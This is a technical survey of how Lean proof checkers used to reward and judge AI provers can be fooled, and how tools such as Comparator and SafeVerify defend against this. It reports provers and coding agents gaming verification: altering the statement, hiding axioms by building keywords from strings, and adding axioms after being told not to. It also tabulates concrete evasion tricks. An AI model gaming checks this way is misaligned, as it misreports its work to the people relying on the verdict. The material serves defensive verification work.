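In a December 2025 discussion, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) wrote that AI systems had rarely exploited Lean's quirks to make a bad proof look believable. He worried that he was focusing too much on adversarial cases, and said that legitimate users of Lean and AI seemed to be using them correctly so far.

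Voss replied with a list of earlier discussions about trusting Lean proofs. Most of the attacks listed came from people deliberately looking for weaknesses, as Limperg did with `falso`. Only the DeepSeek case involved a prover passing off a false proof. The list also included the proofs that the company Harmonic released after the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They used `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on compiled code and has been used to prove `False`. Kim Morrison reviewed each use by hand and concluded that the proofs were fine.

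In Jiang's discussion, Rute mentioned one case from his own work. His team had a problem with its prover Graph2Tac involving an axiom of `False`, which nobody had been careful to check for. He considered this much less remarkable than the DeepSeek case.

Rute's impression that cheating was rare came before the LongCat paper and before Xin and colleagues reported that two coding agents had submitted proofs with a hidden axiom. It was also based largely on proofs that people had shared or published. Users normally see a finished model, after its developers have had a chance to repair the reward and discard bad runs, so only the developers could see that something was wrong at step 80 of the LongCat run.

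## Restricting and inspecting the text a prover may write

The LongCat prover could cheat because it controlled the lines above the target theorem. The simplest defence is to let the prover write only the proof. Developers who want to keep helper lemmas can instead scan the file for suspicious keywords, or parse it and compare it with the original problem. These defences work on source text, so they can reject a file before Lean runs any of its code.

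### A fixed header

*FATE* (2025), which presents a series of algebra benchmarks, reports that models write faulty imports or modify the statement even when the prompt forbids it. In one example, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote its own import lines and opened four namespaces. *FATE* classes this as a failure to follow instructions, not as cheating.

A pipeline can enforce the rule by assembling the file itself. It writes the imports, the `open` lines, any definitions and the target theorem's statement, then pastes in the prover's text. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a proof-search system that builds each candidate from the statement, the steps that Lean has already verified and one continuation from the model.

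Because nothing from the prover comes before the statement, Lean interprets the statement with the trusted definitions, instances and syntax. A fake square root or a local instance would come after the statement and so couldn't change its meaning. An `#exit` in place of the proof produces an error, and the prover can't comment out the theorem because the comment would have to start above it.

The fixed text must include the `:=` that ends the statement, because otherwise a prover can extend the statement. If the fixed text ends in `2 + 2 = 5`, the prover can add `∨ True := Or.inr trivial`. The theorem then states that 2 + 2 = 5 or True, which is easy to prove, and a text match still finds the original wording. In November 2024, *Code with Proofs* (GasStationManager, 2024) announced a website that pastes users' solutions after a given theorem. Solutions had to start with `:=`, which one user,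 Bolton Bailey, hadn't realised at first.

### What a proof body can still do

A proof can set an option for one of its own steps with `set_option ... in`. This should be mostly harmless, because Lean sends the finished theorem to the kernel after the proof ends, when the option no longer applies. Setting `debug.skipKernelTC` this way therefore shouldn't affect the target itself. It might affect auxiliary lemmas that some tactics add during the proof, and the target could then cite a false one. This is inferred from the order of Lean's steps and has not been tested.

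A proof body can also run arbitrary Lean code through Mathlib's `run_tac` tactic. A prover could use this to add an unchecked theorem to the environment, as Limperg did with a custom command.

The prover can also finish its proof and start a new command. Lean ends a proof where the next command begins, so a pipeline that inserts the text without inspecting it will accept both. Commands after the target theorem don't change its statement, but they can affect anything the pipeline appends, such as `#print axioms`.

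This matters more if several attempts share a file. *VERITAS* compiles all the candidates for a step together, as private theorems with different names, so that Lean imports Mathlib and elaborates the shared statement only once. The position of each error message identifies the candidate that failed. If one candidate adds `#exit` after its proof, Lean reports no errors for the candidates below, and a script that accepts every candidate without an error would accept them all. A local instance in the same place would change the statements below it. In training, this would corrupt the rewards of the other candidates without helping the candidate that contains the line.

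A pipeline can check that the prover's text is a single proof and nothing more. Edward van de Meent suggested such a check for GasStationManager's site after Kevin Buzzard and Eric Wieser broke it within about 12 hours of its announcement. At the time, the site only looked for `sorry` warnings and compiled the submitted function separately to stop users from commenting out the theorem. If the header is fixed, a pipeline can do van de Meent's check reliably by having Lean's parser read the body using the header's grammar, which the prover hasn't yet had a chance to change. The check wouldn't stop `run_tac`, which is allowed inside a proof. Wieser thought the site's whole approach was wrong and recommended inspecting the compiled file instead.

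### The cost of losing helper lemmas

A prover that writes only the body can't put lemmas above the theorem, but it can state intermediate results inside the proof with `have`. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* includes a plan for a 1969 Putnam problem that would work either way. The problem asks for a proof that if 24 divides n + 1, then 24 divides the sum of the divisors of n. The plan has four lemmas:

1. n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3.
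2. n leaves remainder 7 when divided by 8.
3. If n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, then 3 divides the sum of its divisors.
4. If n leaves remainder 7 when divided by 8, then 8 divides the sum of its divisors.

The main proof combines separate lemmas, so a pipeline can work on one lemma at a time and keep those that pass. If each lemma were a `have` step instead, all four proofs would have to fit inside one long proof.

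The LongCat team's search through a tree of lemmas works this way. With 118 attempts per problem, adding it raised the model's PutnamBench score from 31.7% to 41.5%. A pipeline could run a similar search with `have` steps, so a body-only rule wouldn't necessarily eliminate the whole gain.

How much a prover loses under a body-only rule also depends on the model. *FATE* examined DeepSeek-R1's attempts at the paper's hardest problems and found that the model rarely wrote new lemmas about the mathematics or definitions that were more than abbreviations. Such a model would lose little under the rule.

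### Compiling the goal in a separate file

The SAIR Foundation's competition, the *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, lets provers write lemmas but not control the statement. Each problem gives two laws about a magma, a set with one binary operation, and asks whether the first law implies the second. Contestants' programs must return a Lean proof either way.

For each problem, the judge writes a file that contains the two laws and defines `Goal`, the claim to prove. The contestant's program returns a second file that imports the first and defines a term `submission` of type `Goal`. The program can put lemmas, definitions and instances above that term. A fake instance there doesn't change `Goal`, because Lean has already turned `Goal` into an explicit term. If the program adds a false hypothesis with `variable`, the type of `submission` no longer matches `Goal`.

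A prover may still be able to tamper with the judge's report, which comes from a custom Lean command called `#judge_report`. If that command runs in a file that imports the submission, the prover could supply a new handler for it, as Leung feared for Codewars. The foundation tests its judge against attempts to inject text into the output, but doesn't specify in its description whether these attempts include replacing the command.

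### Keyword blocklists

A keyword blocklist lets the prover write the whole file but rejects the file if it contains certain words. The SAIR Foundation's judge uses a short blocklist: `sorry`, `admit`, `sorryAx`, `dbg_trace`, `dbgTrace`, `run_tac`, `mkSorry`, `initialize` and `builtin_initialize`. The judge doesn't need to ban local instances or notation because neither can change `Goal`. It checks for forbidden axioms separately.

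*LeanParanoia*, a checking tool for Lean 4, relies more on its blocklist because it works without a trusted statement. Its axiom audit and kernel replay can't catch an altered statement, so it also searches the source for blocked patterns. According to its help text, the default patterns include `local instance` and `local notation`.

Those two patterns match the fake addition and divisibility instances described earlier, but a prover can get the same effects in other ways:

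- An `instance` without the word `local` works just as well.
- The prover can write an ordinary definition and turn it into an instance with `attribute [instance]`.
- `infixl` and `macro_rules` can change what `+` means without the word `notation`.
- Mathlib has a form written `scoped[Foo.Bar]`, which Lean's 4.27.0 release notes mention, for notation and attributes that apply when a given namespace is open.
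- If the tool compares text literally, two spaces or a comment between `local` and `instance` would defeat the match.

The tool's full list may cover some of these, but a longer list also rejects more legitimate files. Even the short patterns reject some. For example, many authors write `attribute [local instance] Classical.propDecidable`, which contains the phrase `local instance` and lets definitions branch on whether any proposition is true. An author might also use local notation to shorten formulas in a few lemmas. *LeanParanoia* has an option to allow chosen patterns, but allowing `local instance` for the legitimate line would presumably allow the fake divisibility instance too.

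Mathlib's developers run text-based checks on their library, but in practice only for code style, and they keep a file of exceptions for false positives. People can maintain such a list for a library they know, but they can't review every file when a training pipeline scores thousands of new ones at each step.

Matching single words can also cause errors. A search for `admit` anywhere in a word would reject a lemma called `admits_solution`, while a whole-word search could miss a banned term inside a longer name. The SAIR Foundation has 24 tests for these distinctions and another 79 that include both attempts to get around the judge and honest proofs that earlier versions wrongly rejected. The tests show that the developers found and fixed false rejections, but neither the tests nor *LeanParanoia*'s documentation gives an error rate. The documentation describes *LeanParanoia* as new, says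 it can't guarantee soundness, and recommends checking critical proofs with a tool that has a trusted statement.

A prover can also evade a text scan by keeping a banned word out of the source. GasStationManager planned to scan the text for `implemented_by` and ban it, because this attribute makes Lean run a different function from the one that proofs are about. Wieser had used it to define a number that Lean could prove was at least 2 but that printed as 0. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of formalised conjectures, points out that it can also make `native_decide` prove false claims. Kim Morrison replied to GasStationManager that someone "could easily subvert a text scan". She didn't explain how, but the coding agent that Xin and colleagues describe shows one way, since it built `axiom` from two strings.

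### Comparing syntax trees

The LongCat team's repair checks the file's structure instead of searching for words. The team wrote a lexer for Lean, which splits the text into words, symbols and comments, and a lightweight parser, which arranges these into a tree of components such as an `open` line, a lemma or the target theorem. The check parses both the problem and the submission, requires the two trees to be consistent, and looks for components associated with cheating.

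Comparing the trees exposes changes to what the problem file already contains, such as a trivial statement under the target's name, a `year` changed from 2025 to 15, or a `theorem` turned into an `unsafe def`. If the comparison covers `open` lines, it should also catch a missing `open Real`. A theorem inside a comment or a string isn't a component of the tree, so the check would treat it as missing.

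Rules on forbidden components cover what the prover adds, such as `#exit`, `axiom`, `opaque`, new macros or a local instance. Redefined names are harder to catch, because a fake `pow` looks like any other helper definition. The check has to compare the names of new definitions with those in the statement, and recognise that `hack.sqrt` can replace `sqrt` once the file opens `hack`. In its account, the team doesn't explain how its check handles this.

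The team says its project page has the checker's source code. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* describes nine patterns that the check is meant to catch but does not list what the check permits. The model card is no more specific. The check must accept helper lemmas, since the model's lemma format requires them. It is less clear whether it accepts notation that only the lemmas use, or an instance for a new type.

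The details of a text restriction determine how many honest files it rejects. In one attempt from *FATE*, DeepSeek-R1 opened a namespace, declared a field `k` with `variable`, defined a ring over it and declared instances for the ring. The definition only abbreviated an object already in the problem, so none of this was an attempt to change the target. But a rule against every new `variable` would reject the file, as would a rule against every new instance.

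The LongCat team doesn't report how long the check takes or how often it rejects genuine proofs. The team used the check both for the reward and to select example proofs for training, so the model could learn to imitate a fake that the check missed.

The nine patterns also leave out `native_decide`. The team's plan for the 1969 Putnam problem uses it to show that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. This use is harmless because the claim is true, but an axiom audit that allows only the three standard axioms would reject the finished proof.

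### When the parser and Lean disagree

An outside parser has a fixed grammar, but a Lean file can add to Lean's grammar partway through. The line `totally_safe_decl hello_world : False`, from the hidden-axiom example, is a valid command only because of the lines above it. A parser that skips commands it doesn't recognise would miss the axiom, while one that rejects them needs a rule for every command that Lean and the imported libraries provide. Even `lemma` comes from Mathlib, not Lean itself.

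A prover has to write its first extension in the grammar that the trusted imports supply. If a check recognised and rejected every command that can extend the grammar, the grammar would stay fixed and the outside parser could read the rest of the file correctly. However, it is difficult to list all of these commands. The LongCat team names `macro`, `elab`, `syntax` and `notation`. Lean also has `infixl` and `macro_rules`, and an ordinary definition with the attribute `@[command_parser]` can add a new command. `run_cmd` runs Lean code directly, and that code can build a declaration from a string. An added import can bring in new syntax from another file.

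The checker's lexer can also read ordinary syntax differently from Lean. In Lean, `'"'` is a single character, a quotation mark. A poorly written lexer might treat that mark as the start of a string that runs to the next quotation mark. A prover could then put an `axiom` between two such characters, where Lean would process it but the check would miss it. There is no evidence that the LongCat lexer has this bug, but a prover makes many attempts during training and needs to find only one such mistake.

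Fixed headers are the least exposed to this problem, since a pipeline can parse the body before the prover has changed anything. The problem also affects keyword searches, because a macro can give a banned command a new name.

Using Lean's own parser for the whole file would remove the disagreement. But each command can change the grammar for the next, so parsing the file means running the prover's code, and the pipeline would need a sandbox. Once Lean has processed the file, the pipeline can compare the compiled theorem with the trusted statement without parsing the source separately.

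## Checking the compiled theorem against a trusted statement

For compiled files, Lean's manual page on validating proofs recommends stricter checks as the risk rises, first listing the axioms, then replaying the proofs, and finally comparing the theorem with a trusted statement.

### Listing axioms and replaying proofs

An axiom audit is reliable only if the compiled file is well formed. In Rute's discussion of a better checker, Mario Carneiro said that Lean's `collectAxioms` function is correct for any environment the kernel would have built, but can behave oddly on a malformed one. A bug in Lean 4.19.0 that Thomas Zhu described probably caused the empty axiom list that Xu saw. Because of the bug, `collectAxioms` skipped any theorem that an error had kept out of the kernel's own environment. Lean's developers fixed the bug, but replaying the file first and auditing the result is still safer.

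lean4checker does the replay. With the `--fresh` flag, it replays the imported files as well as the submitted one. Without the flag, users can tell it to trust some of them, such as Mathlib. A replay also catches accidental errors in how Lean keeps track of what the kernel has checked, for example when it processes several proofs in parallel. Since version 4.28.0, Lean has included the tool under the name `leanchecker`, according to Xin and colleagues.

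lean4checker doesn't validate the format of the `.olean` file, so an attacker could craft one with invalid pointers. It also has no trusted statement to compare the theorem with, which is why Rute's proof of `1 + 0 = 0` passes.

### SafeVerify

GasStationManager adapted lean4checker's code to compare two compiled files. The user compiles a trusted file, in which the target theorem has `sorry` for a proof, and then the prover's submission. *SafeVerify*, the tool's documentation, describes these steps:

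1. SafeVerify replays both files through the kernel and does everything else on the replayed declarations.
2. For each declaration in the trusted file, it looks for one in the submission with the same full name, kind and type. An `unsafe def` in place of a theorem fails here.
3. For definitions, it also compares the bodies. A `year` changed from 2025 to 15 fails here.
4. It lists the axioms behind the submission's theorems and definitions and rejects any that aren't among the three standard ones.

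SafeVerify starts from compiled files, so it can't protect the machine from code that runs during compilation. Its documentation suggests compiling in a sandbox first.

### Comparator

Henrik Böving developed Comparator at the Lean FRO, the organisation that maintains Lean. It includes the sandbox and keeps the submission further away from the program that gives the verdict. In the version that *Comparator* documents in July 2026, it works as follows:

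1. Comparator builds the trusted file and exports its compiled declarations to a data format that other programs can read.
2. It builds the submission in a sandbox. The submission's code can run during the build, but it can write only to the project's build directory and to system devices.
3. A separate sandboxed process exports the submission's compiled declarations.
4. Comparator checks that every declaration used in the target's statement is the same in both exports, including the definitions that those declarations use in turn.
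5. It checks the axioms behind the proof against a list of permitted ones.
6. It sends the submission's declarations through Lean's kernel. Users can also have nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, check them.

The separate export process protects Comparator from malformed `.olean` files. In Rute's discussion of the new verifier, Böving explained that these files contain pointers that Lean follows without checking them. A malicious file might take over the program that reads it. If Comparator read the file itself, the file might make it print "accept". A compromised exporter can only send Comparator false data, which still has to pass the remaining checks. Böving said in October 2025 that those checks took just 176 lines of code.

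### The fake addition under Comparator

For Rute's example, the trusted file would contain `theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := sorry`, and the submission would be his two-line file with the local instance.

Both files build without an error. The difference appears in step 4, inside the type of `foo`:

```lean
@instHAdd Nat instAddNat   -- trusted file
@instHAdd Nat instNatAdd   -- submission
```

Comparator rejects the submission because the two constants differ. Steps 5 and 6 would not have caught the fake.

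The prover can't get around this by naming its own instance `instAddNat`, because the library already uses that full name. It would have to replace Lean's core library with its own version, and the two definitions of `instAddNat` would then differ. Joseph Myers asked about such replacements in the October discussion, and Böving acknowledged that a submission might change a part of the core library that the trusted statement doesn't use. According to its current documentation, Comparator now covers the most dangerous case by always comparing the core declarations that have a special meaning to the kernel.

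### `verify_proof` and what it leaves out

AXLE's `verify_proof` also takes a trusted statement and a candidate file. Xin and colleagues list four grounds for rejection:

- a declaration contains `sorry`;
- it depends on an axiom other than the three standard ones;
- its type doesn't match the trusted statement;
- it has the `unsafe` modifier.

The third rule catches the fake square root and would catch the fake addition. The list includes types but not the bodies of definitions, so it's unclear whether the tool would detect a changed value of `year`.

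Each request runs in its own process, without network access or permission to write files. However, `verify_proof` doesn't replay anything, so an unchecked theorem like the one from lean4checker's test suite passes. Xin and colleagues accept this gap for speed.

Their comparison with stricter tools is weaker evidence about this risk than its sample of 1,000 requests suggests. `verify_proof` and Comparator both accepted 58 requests and both rejected 880, and Comparator ran out of time on the other 62. A wrong acceptance could show up only among the files that `verify_proof` accepted. Finding none among 58 is compatible with a true wrong-acceptance rate of up to about 5%, even for cooperative users.

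### Challenge, bridge and submission

A prover may need several files for its lemmas, while Comparator expects one trusted file and one solution file. lean-eval, a benchmark of formal mathematics that uses Comparator as its only judge, therefore divides each problem into three parts. As *Lean Eval* describes them:

- `Challenge.lean` contains the trusted statement.
- `Submission.lean` contains the prover's work, which can continue in further files in a `Submission` folder.
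- `Solution.lean` is a fixed bridge that directs Comparator to the prover's theorem.

The prover can define anything in its own files. The bridge depends on those files, so a macro in them might change how Lean interprets the bridge. Leung saw the same weakness in Codewars' check file. Such a macro shouldn't help the prover in lean-eval, because Comparator compares the bridge's compiled theorem with `Challenge.lean`, which doesn't import the submission.

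These tools have become much easier to install. In January 2026, James E. Hanson spent an evening trying to get Comparator to work, partly because its exporter had to match his version of Lean exactly. Lean 4.35.0 and 4.36.0-rc2, the versions the lean-eval benchmark supports, now include Comparator as the command `lake comparator`, along with the exporter and both kernels. Users still have to install bubblewrap, a Linux sandbox. lean-eval requires both kernels to accept every proof.

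### Mistakes in the trusted statement

Comparator can show that a submission proves the trusted statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended mathematics. Rute expected many trusted statements to contain mistakes. He also pointed out that many proofs come without an independent statement to compare them with, and suggested extracting one from the finished solution. Böving thought that automating this for AI-written files was a trap, since the whole check relies on the trusted file. Rute then proposed that someone restate the theorem independently and use the submitted result to prove the new version.

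A mistake can also make the trusted statement false, and an honest prover can then only disprove it. Olšák (2026) argued in *Checking disproofs with comparator* that a judge should accept a disproof as an answer, but as he understood it, Comparator could not. One of his workarounds was to put code in the trusted file that automatically adds the negated statement as a second theorem.

### Trusted imports and contaminated machines

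SafeVerify replays the submitted file but not its imports. Carneiro pointed out in May 2025 that if a submission can import a file that the prover controls, that file can contain declarations the kernel never checked. GasStationManager's website avoided this problem by accepting only single files and compiling them in a fixed Lean installation. For larger submissions, a pipeline can check the imported files separately. Carneiro warned that this also needs care, because code in an `initialize` block runs when a checker loads the file containing it.

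Comparator exports what the proof depends on and sends it to the kernel, so the kernel also checks whatever the proof uses from extra imports. The result is reliable only if the trusted file's own imports are sound and nobody has already compiled the submission outside the sandbox, where its code could have edited the trusted file.

This second condition worried Boris Alexeev, who uses AI to work on Erdős problems and often compiles parts of a solution long before it is finished. He was replying to *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025), which asked about people's experience with the tool. Rute suggested keeping the trusted file somewhere safe and combining it with the solution on a fresh machine. He thought an attack on the trusted file was beyond the AI systems of the time, and that Comparator was worth running even when users couldn't meet the condition. A training pipeline should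 be able to meet it by starting each check from a clean copy of the trusted file.

### Problems that ask for a definition

Some problems ask the prover to supply an answer as well as a proof. The trusted file then contains an unfinished definition, and comparing its body with the prover's would make no sense. *Comparator* shows what can go wrong:

```lean
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry
theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
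```

The intended answer is `True` or `False`, with a proof. A submission can instead define `ChallengeSolution` as `RiemannHypothesis`. The theorem then states that the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if the Riemann hypothesis holds, which takes one step to prove. The statement has the expected form, and the proof is valid and needs no extra axioms.

In October 2025, Comparator rejected any submission that filled in a definition used by the target. Users can now list the definitions that a prover may complete. Comparator checks the name, type and axioms of each one, but according to its documentation, another verifier, possibly a person, must always examine the prover's answers.

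SafeVerify automatically allows changes to any definition in the trusted file that depends on `sorry`. This can allow more changes than the author intended. If a complete function `g` calls an unfinished function `f`, then `g` also depends on `sorry`, and the prover may rewrite both.

Myers suggested that the trusted file could contain the answer if it has one standard form, such as a number. The solver would be told only what form to use. He noted that this doesn't work for problems whose answers can legitimately be written in many ways, such as the fourth problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

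### Equivalent statements that don't match

Comparator and SafeVerify compare terms symbol by symbol, so they can reject a correct proof whose statement means the same as the trusted one but compiled differently. Wieser pointed out in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, a discussion started by Patel (2025), that even identical source text can compile to different terms in two files, because Lean may give automatically generated helper declarations different names.

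In the AXLE comparison, SafeVerify rejected 7 (about 12%) of the 58 proofs that `verify_proof` and Comparator both accepted. Lean adds the file's name to the internal name of every private declaration, so private helpers in the trusted file seemed to be missing from the submission. A prover trained with SafeVerify as its checker would receive no reward for these seven proofs, even though they appear to be correct.

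Patel tested SafeVerify on proofs written by coding agents. Of 234 files by Claude Opus 4.5 that compiled without `sorry`, 203 passed. Most of the failures across the agents he tested came from `native_decide`, whose results the kernel can't recheck. Some uses were trivial, such as finding the greatest common divisor of 90 and 92, but one settled an entire Putnam counting problem by brute force. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also occasionally added axioms after being told not to. A high rejection rate therefore doesn't mean the comparison is too strict.

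A checker can instead compare statements up to definitional equality, meaning that Lean can turn one term into the other by unfolding definitions and computing. This is logically safe, since the kernel accepts a proof of one such statement as a proof of the other. `verify_proof` has an option for this comparison. Carneiro favoured having the trusted file define the statement as a proposition and the kernel check that the submitted theorem has that type, much as the SAIR Foundation's judge does with `Goal`. Rute objected that this design becomes awkward when the prover also has to fill in definitions.

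A definitional equality check can still reject valid proofs. According to Zhu, the Seed-Prover team used one for their final submissions and still got a few false rejections. In some cases, a standard `open Classical` line above the theorem had changed the compiled statement in a way that Lean couldn't undo by computation. The team inspected those cases by hand and found no cheating.

### Bugs in the kernel

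All these tools rely on the kernel, and in July and August 2026 Lean's developers fixed several kernel bugs that could let false theorems through. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running code in the same process as the kernel, so it didn't affect Comparator.

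Ramana Kumar found a bug that affected Comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that Lean's kernel failed to check some type arguments in nested inductive types (types whose definition uses the type itself inside another type). A malicious file could use this to prove `False`. nanoda didn't have this bug, but Kumar wrote a proof that exploited both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Running two kernels therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists another bug, in the handling of universe levels, that affected Comparator users who ran only Lean's kernel.

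### What the checks cost

In October 2025, Böving timed Comparator on a new proof of an Erdős problem, and it took 20 seconds on one core of a desktop processor. Kevin Buzzard, who had feared it would take an hour, found 20 seconds acceptable for a check that someone runs only once. Böving thought it was far too slow for training. He guessed that a training check would need to finish in about a second or less, but said he had no real intuition for how long training cycles take.

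Checking the 8,192 proofs in one round of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's training would take about 46 core-hours at 20 seconds each, compared with 2.3 at one second each. Rute pointed out that only proofs that compile need the full check, which lowers the average checking time per attempt when most attempts fail.

Xin and colleagues measured larger gaps on their 1,000 requests, using a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors that handled four requests at a time:

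| Tool | Median time | Requests per second | Verdict within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_proof` | 0.97 s | 0.43 | 100% |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 s | 0.107 | 99.9% |
| Comparator | 95.7 s | 0.026 | 93.8% |

They attribute the gap to work that the stricter tools repeat for every request, including loading imports and replaying declarations. Comparator is slow even for tiny proofs. Axiom Math's *comparator*, which documents an online version of the tool, includes a sample run that took 5.3 seconds to check that 2 + 2 = 4.

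When Rute asked whether Comparator rechecks all of Mathlib, Böving answered "Totally", but the 20-second figure suggests that it rechecks only the part a proof depends on. *Checker "kiota"*, a page of results for another independent kernel, reports that the kernel took about 37 minutes to check the whole library.

### The dispute over a fast mode

Rute and Limperg wanted a version of Comparator that trusts Mathlib. Böving described how it could work, using a method the participants called the axiom trick. When the exporter reaches a theorem in a trusted library, it exports the statement as an axiom and adds that axiom to the permitted list. The kernel then skips the theorem's proof. It still has to process the library's definitions, because the submission may depend on what they unfold to.

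Limperg was mainly concerned about money, because expensive graphics processors sit idle during training while the pipeline checks each batch of proofs. He also asked for Mathlib to stay in memory between checks. Rute was more concerned about safety. He argued that without a fast and reliable checker, developers would train models to exploit weaknesses in the rest of Lean, possibly without noticing. He wanted the slow version to remain the default for final benchmark results and anything else important.

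Böving replied that a fast mode would make it unclear what passing the official tool meant. He wanted Comparator to be the "ultimate judge", and said most of its running time went into the precautions that made it worth using. Limperg thought clear documentation and a secure default would solve the problem, and warned that without an official fast mode, people would copy the code into unofficial tools. Niels Voss asked that any fast version at least have a different name, because if people confused the two, a flaw in the fast version would damage trust in the full one.

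For training, there is a strong case for trusting Mathlib, because rechecking its proofs for every submission adds little if the developers have checked their copy once and the prover can't change it. Böving's concern about what a verdict means is more a reason to give the fast checker a separate name, as Voss proposed, than to do without it. The sandbox is harder to give up, because the prover's code can still run during compilation.

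Comparator's July 2026 documentation doesn't mention a fast mode. Limperg co-wrote the AXLE paper, whose `verify_proof` tool meets the speed target but checks less than he and Rute had asked for, because it doesn't send the submission's own declarations through the kernel again. SafeVerify is closer to their request because it replays the submission through the kernel without rechecking Mathlib. It took about ten seconds per proof in the AXLE comparison, partly because it reloads Mathlib each time.

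## Which tricks survive the checks that training pipelines report

Developers who describe how they train provers mostly report a reward based on compilation. Benchmarks often check finished proofs more strictly, but by then training has already reinforced whatever the weaker check accepted.

### What developers report checking

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bases about 1.0 of its reward on whether the proof compiles and about 0.2 on whether the output follows the required format. When a proof fails, the pipeline adds Lean's error messages to the prompt and the model tries again. The paper's description of the reward doesn't mention comparing the theorem with the original. The prompt supplies the imports, the `open` lines and the statement, then asks for the final Lean code. This suggests that the model returns the whole file and could change the lines above the theorem.

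The team trained one of its two models from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and ran its experiments in Lean 4.9.0, the version in which `apply?` could hide a `sorry`. The new model could therefore have used this trick, but the setup doesn't show that it did.

Zhang and colleagues, who built the first Leanabell-Prover, also reward compilation, but the prompt they print leaves less room for tricks because it ends at `:= by` and the model continues with tactics. When they describe the reward, they don't mention anything that would stop the model from finishing the proof and starting a new command.

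Kim and Yun checked proofs in an interactive Lean session, using a pre-release of Lean 4.9.0, and treated any attempt that took more than 15 seconds as a failure. A short limit can favour fakes, because a file that stops at `#exit` compiles quickly while a long genuine proof may run out of time. They don't mention a statement comparison or an axiom audit when describing how they verified proofs.

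DeepSeek-Prover-V2 earned its reward whenever Lean verified a proof. *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025) describes Kimina-Prover and AlphaProof as sharing the same basic design, in which the proof checker supplies the reward directly. Kimina Lean Server reports errors and uses of `sorry`, but Kimina-Prover's developers may have added other checks. A syntax-tree check would have taken extra work. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) reports having to extend the server to get syntax trees for its system, which breaks theorems into smaller goals.

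The evidence about Kimina-Prover's finished proofs is better. GasStationManager ran SafeVerify on its published MiniF2F solutions and found that 11 used `native_decide` and all the others passed. Since SafeVerify compares each theorem with a trusted statement, passing is also evidence against fake instances and notation. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* audited Goedel-Prover-V2 and found no hidden `sorry`. SafeVerify also has a version for checking Seed-Prover's published solutions. None of these results show what the rewards checked when those models were trained.

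Mistral, a French AI company, keeps a copy of SafeVerify. *SafeVerify*'s documentation lists a web app, a coding-problem site and a theorem-bounty marketplace as users, and says PutnamBench's leaderboard has used the tool for some submissions. The documentation doesn't mention training, so Mistral's copy isn't evidence that the company used SafeVerify to reward a prover.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* gives the clearest account of a change in checks. The team first rewarded proofs that compiled and kept the target theorem, then added a syntax-tree check. One of the paper's prompts allows the theorem to differ only in whitespace, which suggests that the consistency check compared text. For benchmark scores, the team reports using the Lean server and a theorem consistency check, but doesn't say whether it also searched those proofs for forbidden components.

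*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which a task counts as solved only if the completed file passes a fresh verification that allows no bypasses. Kimina Lean Server can guide the search while parts of the proof are unfinished. For one group of tasks, a separate grader also restricts syntax, checks for forbidden axioms, and confirms that the file proves both the main theorem and the required helper results.

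Some evaluations reduce the problem by limiting what they accept from the model. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 500 theorems from software verification projects. The model writes a block of tactics, and the evaluation program inserts it into the original file before compiling it. *FrontierMath Erdős* lets the model work on a whole submission but accepts it only if it passes Comparator. Only the Lean source leaves the model's container, so the model gains nothing by changing the local copy of Mathlib or the problem file.

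### Ten tricks and six checks

The verdicts in the table apply when the prover returns a whole file and the pipeline runs each check alone. "R" means a source reports the result or documents a rule against the trick. "D" means the verdict is derived from how the check works.

| Trick | Compile check | Text match | Syntax-tree check | Axiom audit | Kernel replay | Statement comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
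| Shadowed name | Missed (R): proof is valid | Missed (D): wording unchanged | Depends (D): must spot reused names | Missed (D): no extra axiom | Missed (D): proof is valid | Caught (R): constant differs |
| Target in another namespace | Missed (D): file is valid | Missed (D): wording unchanged | Depends (D): must track namespaces | Depends (D): needs full root name | Missed (R): doesn't look for target | Caught (D): full name differs |
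| Added variable | Missed (R): proof is valid | Missed (D): change is elsewhere | Caught (R): new `variable` line | Missed (D): hypothesis isn't an axiom | Missed (D): proof is valid | Caught (D): extra argument |
| Notation | Missed (R): proof is valid | Missed (D): wording unchanged | Depends (D): must know every notation command | Missed (D): no extra axiom | Missed (R): trusts the statement | Caught (D): term differs |
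| Local instance | Missed (R): proof is valid | Missed (D): wording unchanged | Depends (D): must know every way to add instances | Missed (R): no extra axiom | Missed (R): proof is valid | Caught (D): instance differs |
| Hidden-axiom macro | Missed (R): axioms are legal | Missed (D): wording unchanged | Depends (D): must reject the macro | Caught (R): axiom is listed | Missed (D): axioms are legal | Missed (D): statement matches |
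| Altered audit command that hides an axiom | Missed (D): new handlers are legal | Missed (D): wording unchanged | Depends (D): must reject the handler | Depends (D): must run outside the file | Missed (D): axioms are legal | Missed (D): statement matches |
| Kernel-skipping option | Missed (R): kernel doesn't run | Missed (D): wording unchanged | Depends (D): needs a rule on options | Missed (D): no extra axiom | Caught (R): kernel rejects proof | Missed (D): statement matches |
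| Unsafe declaration | Missed (R): circularity is legal | Depends (D): must include `theorem` | Caught (R): forbidden modifier | Missed (D): no extra axiom | Missed (D): circularity is legal | Caught (R): kind differs |
| Early exit | Missed (R): warning, no error | Missed (D): wording remains | Caught (R): forbidden command | Depends (D): must require the target | Missed (R): doesn't look for target | Caught (D): target is missing |

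The three catches reported in the syntax-tree column come from the LongCat team's list of patterns that its check is meant to find. The team doesn't give a detection rate for each pattern.

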